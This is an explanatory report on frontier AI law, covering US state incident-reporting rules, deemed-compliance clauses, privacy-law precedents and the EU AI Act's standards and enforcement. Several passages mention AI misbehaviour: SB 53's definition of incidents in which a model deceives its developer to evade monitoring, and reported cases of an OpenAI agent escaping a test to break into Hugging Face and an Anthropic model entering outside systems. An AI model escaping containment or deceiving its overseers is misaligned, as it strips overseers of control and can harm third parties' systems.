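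The law firm Pillsbury told clients in 2025 that certification could become a "strategic asset" because of the legal protection. This protection is risky because developers choose and pay their certifiers. If a certificate defeats lawsuits, developers have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers have a reason to be lenient. The early bill tried to limit this by letting the attorney general set minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest. But a certificate from a careless certifier would still have defeated a victim's claim.

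By July 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state commission to write safety standards for AI auditors to apply. Its supporters no longer relied on legal protection as the incentive. The Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), argued that the standards would give developers who exceeded the minimum "a credible way to show it." The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that states would end up with conflicting standards and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. An August amendment removed the commission.

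The final version became law in September and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, but no company has to hire one. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

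The clause offers a very small reward, because a judge would probably have let a jury hear about a serious safety audit anyway. It mainly settles any argument about whether the audit is relevant, and leaves the jury to decide how much the audit proves.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still thought the clause went too far. In a letter opposing the bill, it argued that companies might feel they had to buy an audit in case someone later sued them. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit couldn't by itself establish negligence. Under the law, failing to meet one of the standards doesn't create liability by itself, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask why a company had skipped an audit that its competitors paid for. If the Alliance is right, this modest clause may encourage audits more than its wording suggests, because it leaves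 the liability in place.

The Alliance also said it supported *requiring* risk management programs and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Colorado had repealed such requirements three months earlier, after heavy pressure from industry.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to use the same kind of verifier. Twice a year, they would have to hire a verification organization licensed by a federal center to check their compliance and assess their safety practices. A developer that refused would be breaking the law, while in California it would only be giving up a piece of evidence. The center could refer problems to the US attorney general. The California committee's summary of the draft mentions no liability shield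 in return for these checks.

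## Laws that accept compliance with another law

California, New York and Illinois each have a deemed-compliance clause that lets developers of the largest AI models meet some state requirements by following a federal standard instead. The states wrote these clauses to prepare for a federal AI law that Congress hasn't passed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

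The clauses mostly concern the duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. An incident counts if someone is hurt or killed because a more person stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or because a developer lost control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

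### How a federal rule would count

Suppose Congress required developers to report such incidents to a federal center within 10 days. Before a developer could follow that law instead of reporting to California, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to adopt a regulation designating the federal law. It could do so only if the federal reporting standard was "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's, and the federal law was intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to declare to the office that it was relying on the federal law. After that, California would treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it met the federal standard.

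If the developer then took 12 days to report an incident to the federal center, it would violate SB 53, even though California normally allows 15 days. The clause is much stronger than an exemption because it replaces one enforceable deadline with another.

It is less certain that a developer would be penalized for the violation. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million when a large developer "fails to report an incident as required" by the reporting section. A developer that reported after 12 days could argue that it owed no penalty because it had met California's own deadline. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

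A developer can also withdraw its declaration at any time, and SB 53 sets no notice period. A developer that expected to miss the 10-day deadline could withdraw on day nine and go back to California's 15-day deadline. The loophole is small because the developer would still have every duty to the state that it had before the federal law existed.

The other two states' clauses follow the same steps but differ in ways that matter:

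| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does the state have to designate a qualifying standard? | No | No | Yes |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and outside audits |
| Does the state get copies of federal reports? | Not required | Required | Not required |

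The 10-day federal law would be too slow for New York, where the deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. It would fail in Illinois for the same reason and because it doesn't require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the audit requirement as a fourth condition that the other states lack. A developer operating in all three states could therefore use the federal law only in California, which would save it very little work.

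Real rules would be harder to compare than 10 days and 15 days. A federal rule might require a report within 48 hours but cover only incidents that kill someone, making it stricter than New York's on timing but looser on scope. "Substantially equivalent" leaves that judgment to state officials, and neither New York nor California requires its officials to designate anything. A developer that thinks a federal rule is plainly equivalent has no right to rely on it until the state agrees.

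Illinois's agency "shall" designate a qualifying federal standard, so a developer there would have a stronger argument against a refusal. Illinois may also excuse developers from more duties. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, deems a developer compliant "with this Act," not just with one section. Read literally, this text might free a developer that met a federal standard on incidents, risk and audits from Illinois's whistleblower protections, even if the federal standard had none. The words "to the extent" support a narrower reading. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the signed law that way, limiting the clause to the corresponding requirements.

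The federal government might also weaken a rule after a state has designated it. California and New York must then revoke the designation, a safeguard that Montana's clause on the "latest version" of NIST's framework lacks. But neither California nor New York sets a deadline for this, and developers could keep using the weaker rule until the state revokes the designation.

### Reports the state might never see

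SB 53 explicitly allows a federal standard to qualify even if it doesn't require reports to California. If developers chose such a standard, the Office of Emergency Services might receive no incident reports from them. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and any unreported incidents would be missing from it.

Enforcement would also be harder. Missing a federal deadline would violate California law, but a federal agency might be the only one that knew. California would then have to learn of the violation from that agency or from an insider. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated the law, which would include failing to file the federal report.

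New York closed this gap in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office, has broad power to make rules under the act. California gave its office no such power. New York could therefore tell developers in advance what it will accept as equivalent.

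The copies would cost a developer almost nothing, since the report already exists. California seems to have no good reason to do without them.

### No federal standard qualifies yet

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page directed developers to file their reports through the state's own portal and mentioned no federal alternative. In September, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) still described designation as something the states would do in the future and noted that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law.

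The main federal arrangements are voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

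Being voluntary doesn't by itself disqualify these arrangements, because California and New York would accept a federal "guidance document", and guidance is usually voluntary. If CAISI published guidance advising developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, either state could designate it. Under the clause, a developer that declared its reliance on the guidance would then have a duty to follow it, and would break state law by ignoring it.

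The main obstacle is that the federal arrangements cover testing a model before release but don't oblige anyone to report what happens afterward. Testing can reveal dangerous abilities, but a state office would have no federal reporting standard to compare with its own.

Some federal rules do bind companies but fall short in other ways. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to people who weren't US citizens, in what CSIS describes as an export control directive. That order restricts who may use a model and doesn't address incident reporting. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. That rule is meant to inform investors, so it would probably fail the condition about catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer might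 not count as a cybersecurity incident.

Illinois's law would be harder to satisfy because the federal standard must *require* outside audits, and guidance can really only recommend them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the June order as consistent with the Trump administration's preference for voluntary engagement. As long as that preference lasts, Illinois's agency will probably have no federal standard to designate.

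Two sources suggest reasons to write a clause that nobody can use. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, suggested that the clause might lay the groundwork for a national standard on reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster offers a more defensive reason. Federal law can displace a state law even if Congress doesn't say so, for example when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A state law that already accepts an equivalent federal rule gives a court less reason to find such a conflict.

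This argument is sensible but limited. If Congress expressly barred states from regulating frontier models, the clause wouldn't save the state laws. The clause also helps only when the federal law is at least as strict as the state's. If the federal deadline were 30 days, a company could complain that New York's 72-hour deadline undermined it. The clause would give that company no relief, and a court might have to decide the conflict.

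### OpenAI's shortcut

OpenAI had asked California for something much more generous. On August 11, 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU's code of practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had announced the week before the letter that it intended to sign the code, and was already working with CAISI.

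Lehane argued that the EU code already created requirements similar to those California was considering, so a separate state regime would duplicate them. CSIS's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks partly supports this. It found that American state bills and the EU code share core requirements to publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, and that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current state law. A company that actually followed the EU code would be doing most of what California wanted. Making its staff write the same thing twice would take time they could spend on safety.

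He also argued that federal agencies have access to sensitive information and national security expertise, and can run tests that "a state simply cannot do." That is probably true, but it is a weak objection to SB 53, which doesn't require California to test anything. The law requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and a state office doesn't need security clearances to receive those reports.

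Lehane's other arguments were about competition. He warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for slow construction, and said that Chinese developers would probably ignore state rules that burdened their American competitors. These are reasons to keep state requirements light, but they don't show that a signature is a good substitute for the requirements that remain.

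The weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that it would give a developer credit for signing a framework such as the EU code. SB 53 instead gives credit for meeting a federal standard, and makes failing that standard a violation. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could sign the EU code, neglect parts of it, and still count as compliant in California unless the state added a condition that OpenAI's letter didn't mention. European officials might act, but they would be protecting people in Europe, and California's attorney general couldn't make them act quickly.

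A federal testing agreement would be an even weaker substitute. It lets the government examine a model, but the company doesn't have to publish a framework or report incidents unless the agreement requires it. Under Lehane's proposal, this voluntary agreement would replace duties that carry penalties, and the company could end it if it lost interest.

The September 5 version of SB 53, dated less than a month after OpenAI's letter, included the designation clause. Whether or not the letter influenced it, the clause was much narrower than OpenAI's proposal. It applied only to incident reporting and let the state decide which federal standards were equivalent. Because it accepted only federal standards, the EU code can't qualify.

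OpenAI's formula came closer to becoming law in Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a failed 2026 bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters. A developer would ordinarily have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report. But a developer that had only "produced" a similar protocol would have counted as having done all this if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

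Under the bill, the federal agreement had to leave the agency free to release information about its evaluations of public models, and the developer had to certify to the state's attorney general that its agreement qualified. A false certificate would have been a violation. But the conditions did not require the developer to act on the agency's findings. A developer could have released a model that did badly in the government's tests for biological risks and still kept its protection from liability.

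### New York tried this with hospitals and banks

State privacy laws have had deemed-compliance clauses for years, so there is some experience with them. New York's SHIELD Act, whose security rules took effect in March 2020, requires businesses to use reasonable safeguards for New Yorkers' private information. It treats a business as compliant if it is "subject to, and in compliance with" certain other security rules, including the federal rules for health care (HIPAA) and banking, and the New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation.

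Because New York's law requires compliance, a hospital that neglects HIPAA loses its protection, and the attorney general can pursue it under the SHIELD Act for up to $5,000 per violation. Virginia's consumer privacy law, by contrast, exempts financial institutions that are *subject to* the federal banking privacy law, so a bank there stays exempt from the state law even while it is breaking the federal one.

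Being covered by HIPAA didn't protect Heidell, Pittoni, Murphy & Bach, a law firm that defends New York hospitals, from liability under state law, because the firm hadn't done what HIPAA required. HIPAA applied to the firm because it handled patient records for its clients. In 2021, attackers got in through flaws in its email server that Microsoft had released patches for months earlier, and took data on about 114,000 people. The attorney general concluded that the firm had broken both HIPAA and state law, and the firm paid $200,000 in March 2023.

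The case of EyeMed, a vision insurer, shows why a company's own word isn't enough. In 2020 attackers got into an EyeMed email account that contained data on about 2.1 million people. EyeMed settled with New York's attorney general for $600,000 in January 2022 and agreed that October to pay the state's Department of Financial Services another $4.5 million. The company had certified every year that it complied with the department's cybersecurity regulation, but investigators found that it hadn't required a second login step throughout its email system and that employees shared the account's password. The department concluded that the certifications were wrong. If New York had accepted them at face value, EyeMed could also have used them to claim compliance under the SHIELD Act.

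Both cases ended in settlements, and no reported court decision seems to establish how much of HIPAA a business can violate before it is no longer "in compliance". This matters because almost every large hospital probably violates some part of HIPAA on any given day. A judge might hold that one minor lapse ends the protection, or that only a failure connected to the breach does. The phrase "to the extent that" in the frontier AI laws handles this a little better, since a developer that meets most of a federal standard still gets credit for the part it meets.

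In 2009, Congress gave state attorneys general the power to enforce HIPAA, so New York could have sued Heidell Pittoni under federal law even without the SHIELD Act. A future federal AI law might instead leave enforcement entirely to a federal agency. A state could then enforce the federal standard only through the sentence that makes failing it a violation of state law.

The duty to send copies also has a precedent here. Under New York's breach law, a health company that reports a breach to the federal health department must also notify the state's attorney general within five business days. Connecticut added a similar condition in 2021, when it began treating companies that comply with HIPAA as complying with its own breach law. Both states accept the federal notice to patients but still require companies to tell the state about the breach.

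### Children's websites and the case of Aristotle

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) accepts a substitute from a private organization. Under the law, websites and apps for children under 13 generally need a parent's permission to collect the children's data. If a company joins a program that the FTC has approved and follows its guidelines, the FTC treats the company as complying with most of the federal rule.

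To be approved, a program must have guidelines that give children at least substantially the same protection as the federal rule. It must also review each member every year and discipline those that break its guidelines. These conditions look strict, but members choose and pay their program, so the programs have the same reason to be lenient as the certifiers in the early version of California's SB 813.

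The FTC approved the program run by Aristotle International, a political data and technology company, in 2012. By 2021 the agency's staff suspected that Aristotle wasn't monitoring its members well enough, and warned that it could lose its approval. Aristotle withdrew, and in August 2021 the FTC took it off the list, the first time a program had left in this way. Its members could no longer use Aristotle's guidelines to claim compliance, so they had to join another program or answer directly to the FTC under the federal rule. The agency doesn't appear to have fined Aristotle.

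A company could keep claiming compliance with Aristotle's guidelines even though nobody properly checked whether it followed them, and the FTC took nine years to act. The guidelines themselves may have been adequate.

Aristotle was not the only program with problems. TRUSTe, which ran another approved program, paid the FTC $200,000 in a 2014 settlement over its privacy seals. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 after the attorney general found that it hadn't properly checked popular children's websites for illegal tracking. The FTC also caught Miniclip, a game company that kept advertising its membership in a program for about four years after the program ended that membership.

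In the best outside test, Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 free children's Android apps in 2018 and recorded what data they sent out. Most of the apps were potentially violating the federal rule. The researchers found no clear sign that apps from companies in the approved programs protected children's privacy any better. The programs may still have helped, because companies that join may differ from those that don't, but a parent who saw a program's seal would reasonably have expected a visible difference.

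In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to require the programs to publish their member lists and report to the agency in more detail. Outsiders such as researchers and state attorneys general can now at least find out which companies claim the protection.

### What a federal AI law would have to offer

These cases suggest a two-part test for any clause of this kind. First, someone other than the company must judge whether the substitute is as strict as the original, and must keep checking how it works in practice after approving it. Second, the substitute must be binding, either because it is already law or because the clause makes not complying with it a violation.

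The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill that would make large developers hire licensed verifiers, is the most obvious candidate so far. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft's independent assessments would be mandatory. That would satisfy the second half of the test and could meet Illinois's condition on audits. State officials would still have to decide whether two reviews a year by a federally licensed verifier are as demanding as Illinois's yearly audit, which has its own rules on the auditor's expertise and financial interests. They would also need to find an incident-reporting deadline close to 72 hours somewhere in federal law.

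New York is somewhat prepared for that work because its AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which checked whether EyeMed's certificates were accurate. California's office mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, although its cybersecurity center handles the AI reports.

California may also raise its own requirements before any federal law is in place. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November press release, contrasts the state's plans with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington." It recommends wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards written by the state, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If the legislature widened the reporting duty, a federal rule that matched the current SB 53 might no longer be equivalent.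 The Office of Emergency Services would then have to refuse to designate the rule or revoke any existing designation.

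## The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets binding safety requirements and uses voluntary standards to show companies one way of meeting them. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as a "high-risk" AI system. A vendor selling it to a recruiting firm must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, make sure people can oversee it, and give it an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't define that level for hiring software. A technical standard can fill in some of that detail, and a vendor that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

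The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, when it adopted what the European Ombudsman calls the "New Approach". Legislators write the essential requirements for a product such as a toy or an elevator, and standards bodies work out the technical details.

### What a company gets, and what it still owes

Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, presumes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonized standard, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A harmonized standard is one that a European standards body wrote at the European Commission's request. It creates the presumption only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate under that standard doesn't create the presumption.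 Dhiman warns companies not to treat voluntary certification and legal conformity as interchangeable.

The vendor can ignore the harmonized standard without breaking the law, but it then loses the presumption of conformity. It must still meet every requirement in the Act and show how in its own technical documents. If it falls short, it can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. By contrast, a Montana utility that considers NIST's framework and rejects all of it may have done everything the law requires of it regarding the framework.

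Following harmonized standards can also save a manufacturer money, because some EU product laws then let it skip an outside inspection. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip the inspection only if it has also followed harmonized standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for such AI. No complete set of these standards or specifications exists yet.

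### One standard ready, and a law delayed

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the AI standards through a joint committee. Experts, many employed by companies, draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to use the standards before the requirements applied.

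Part of the problem is that AI is hard to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI systems behave somewhat randomly and depend heavily on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. A standard for ladders can specify a weight that every ladder must hold, but nobody has agreed on a similar test for whether hiring software is fair.

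The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took legal effect on October 14, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. No other AI Act standard appears to have reached that stage by early December. The Act calls a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, such as the hiring software's vendor, a provider. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system a provider needs under Article 17, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to develop and maintain its AI. Following EN 18286 would help the vendor show that it is well organized, but not that its software is accurate or unbiased.

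For high-risk AI, Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity only for the section of the Act on the systems themselves. The only standard available covers Article 17, which is in the next section, so read literally, Article 40 gives no presumption to a company that follows it. Legislators wrote the 2026 amendments as if standards could create a presumption for both sections, but they amended Article 40 without fixing this wording. A court would probably still read the Act as allowing a presumption for both.

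Those amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The legislators gave late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The absence of these voluntary standards therefore helped delay binding requirements for all the companies covered.

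The Commission wanted to link the start of the requirements to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. This is better for safety because if the standards committee is late again, companies will have to meet the requirements without the presumption of conformity, unless legislators vote for another delay.

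Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a vendor starts selling its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software usually changes often, so the exemption may not last long for many products. But it gives vendors a reason to release early and avoid large revisions, including ones that would make the product safer.

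### Are the standards law?

The EU's Court of Justice first said in a dispute over crushed rock that harmonized standards are part of EU law, although private bodies write them and companies don't have to follow them.

James Elliott Construction built a youth center in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and walls cracked. The builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued, arguing that the rock wasn't of "merchantable quality", as Irish law required. A harmonized standard covered this kind of rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the standard and whether the standard decided the case.

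In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret the standard, because the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference, and the law gave products that met it a presumption of conformity. But it also held that the presumption didn't settle the contract dispute. The presumption existed to let products circulate freely within the EU, so the Irish courts could judge for themselves whether the rock supplied to the builder was good enough.

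By the same reasoning, a recruiting firm could probably still sue its vendor over defective software that met every AI standard. The presumption helps the vendor with regulators and doesn't work like Ohio's safe harbor, which defeats a victim's negligence claim.

The second case was about public access to the standards. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonized standards, three on the safety of toys and one on testing how much nickel certain products release. The Commission refused, citing the copyright and commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell such documents. A lower EU court upheld the refusal.

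The Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024). It held that harmonized standards are part of EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them. Someone who can't see a toy standard can't check whether a product meets it or find out what protection the law offers. The Court didn't decide whether copyright protects the standards. It ruled only on a request for documents, so it didn't order anyone to publish every standard online.

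LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) lists the ruling among the developments that put the AI Act's presumption at risk, alongside late standards and a debate over how closely to follow ISO and IEC. The worry is probably about money, because European standards often reuse ISO and IEC text, and the two bodies may be less willing to share it if citation in the Official Journal entitles anyone to a free copy. But the ruling clearly helps job applicants who want to know what the law expects of hiring software.

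### Private committees and public questions

The most common criticism of this system is that it lets private committees decide questions about safety and fundamental rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies.

Suppose hiring software accepts 60 percent of qualified men and 54 percent of qualified women. The Act requires the vendor to look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. If a standard allowed a gap of up to eight points, an unelected committee would have decided how much inequality regulators should normally accept. The committee could avoid that decision by telling each vendor to set and document its own limit, but then the standard would have the same weakness as NIST's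 framework.

Defenders of the system answer first that the committee includes more than companies. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 organizations with partner or liaison status, including Europe's main trade union confederation, the consumer group ANEC and a network of equality bodies. These organizations can comment on drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

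This reply is only partly convincing. The partner organizations can comment, but only the national standards bodies vote, and a charity can rarely pay someone to attend technical meetings for three years. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

The standards committee's text has no legal effect until the Commission accepts it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review the substance of each standard and cite it only if it accurately reflects the Act. Under Article 41, the Commission can also write "common specifications" in some circumstances, including when the standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. A company that doesn't follow those specifications has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

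So elected legislators set the duty, and public officials can reject a committee's interpretation of it. That control may be weaker in practice. The first standard is arriving more than a year late, so the Commission will be under pressure to accept whatever the committee finishes, because rejecting a weak standard could leave companies with none when the requirements start to apply.

### How to overcome the presumption

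A national regulator can still act against a system that follows a harmonized standard. The presumption is rebuttable and applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a vendor that followed a standard on data quality could not rely on that standard in a dispute about human oversight.

Suppose the vendor also followed a future standard on bias, but its software kept rejecting qualified older applicants. The regulator could demand the vendor's documentation and test the system. If it found a breach of the Act, it could order the vendor to fix the software or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 82, it can also require action when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

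A member state or the European Parliament can also challenge a harmonized standard itself by filing a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the law. The Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's citation. France filed an objection to a standard for manual radial arm saws. In 2015 the Commission cited the standard but excluded a clause on guards, so a manufacturer that followed the clause got no presumption that its guards were safe enough.

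Individuals can't file this kind of objection, but they can complain to a regulator about a particular system. If they are in a lawsuit where the standard matters, they can also ask the national court to refer a question to the Court of Justice, as happened in the dispute over the Dublin youth center.

### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53, their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

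No harmonized standard covers these duties yet, so the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some of its commitments are precise. For example, a company that signs the safety chapter should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. Other commitments leave more to the company, which must set and justify its own level of acceptable risk.

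Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is available, but this is weaker than the presumption of conformity in Article 40. In the 2026 amendments, legislators noted that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Following the code gives a company a recognized way to organize its evidence, but the Commission can find that the company broke Article 55 without first rebutting a presumption. A signature alone, which OpenAI wanted California to accept, is even weaker evidence of compliance.

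*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, and complained in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta still has the same duties as Google, and in practice the code has become the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that the provider might receive more requests for information than signatories. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes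 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that regulators now expect a company to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model taken off the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

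The European Commission says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient.

The office used one of those powers within weeks. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports, with extra questions about Article 55 for the providers of the most powerful models. The Spanish blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. A company can be fined just for giving misleading answers, so even these requests oblige companies to be careful about what they claim.

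The first hard case came from the summer's security incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterward. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

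The office hasn't announced a fine or a finding that any provider broke the Act. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is weak evidence of reluctance. The office's resources are a bigger concern. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38 people in the 2027 budget, he reports. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

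The investigation may also depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exemption covers the tests. The companies would find it harder to claim the exemption if the agents ran on models they had already released. The AI Office could also argue that the duties to assess risks and secure a model make little sense if they begin only at release, since most of the work has to happen earlier. No court has decided the question. If the lawyers are right, a developer could let an unreleased model escape during a test without breaching Article 55, whether or not it had signed the code.

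## Laws that make a company publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and follow it. The law itself contains few instructions for making an AI model safe. The major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 the state has been able to fine a developer for breaking its own.

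Voluntary standards such as the NIST AI RMF can become binding in the same way. The California Legislature listed ten topics that every framework must cover. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." A developer could write, "We have read NIST's framework and don't use it," and probably satisfy that requirement, because the sentence describes its approach. But if it wrote that it carries out all 72 of NIST's subcategories before releasing a model, skipping one would break the law.

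### What a developer may choose

The other topics include how the developer decides that a model is dangerously capable, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. A developer must address all ten topics. But SB 53 doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted after the law passed.

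| Subject | What the developer chooses | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | Which to use, if any | A description of its approach to them |
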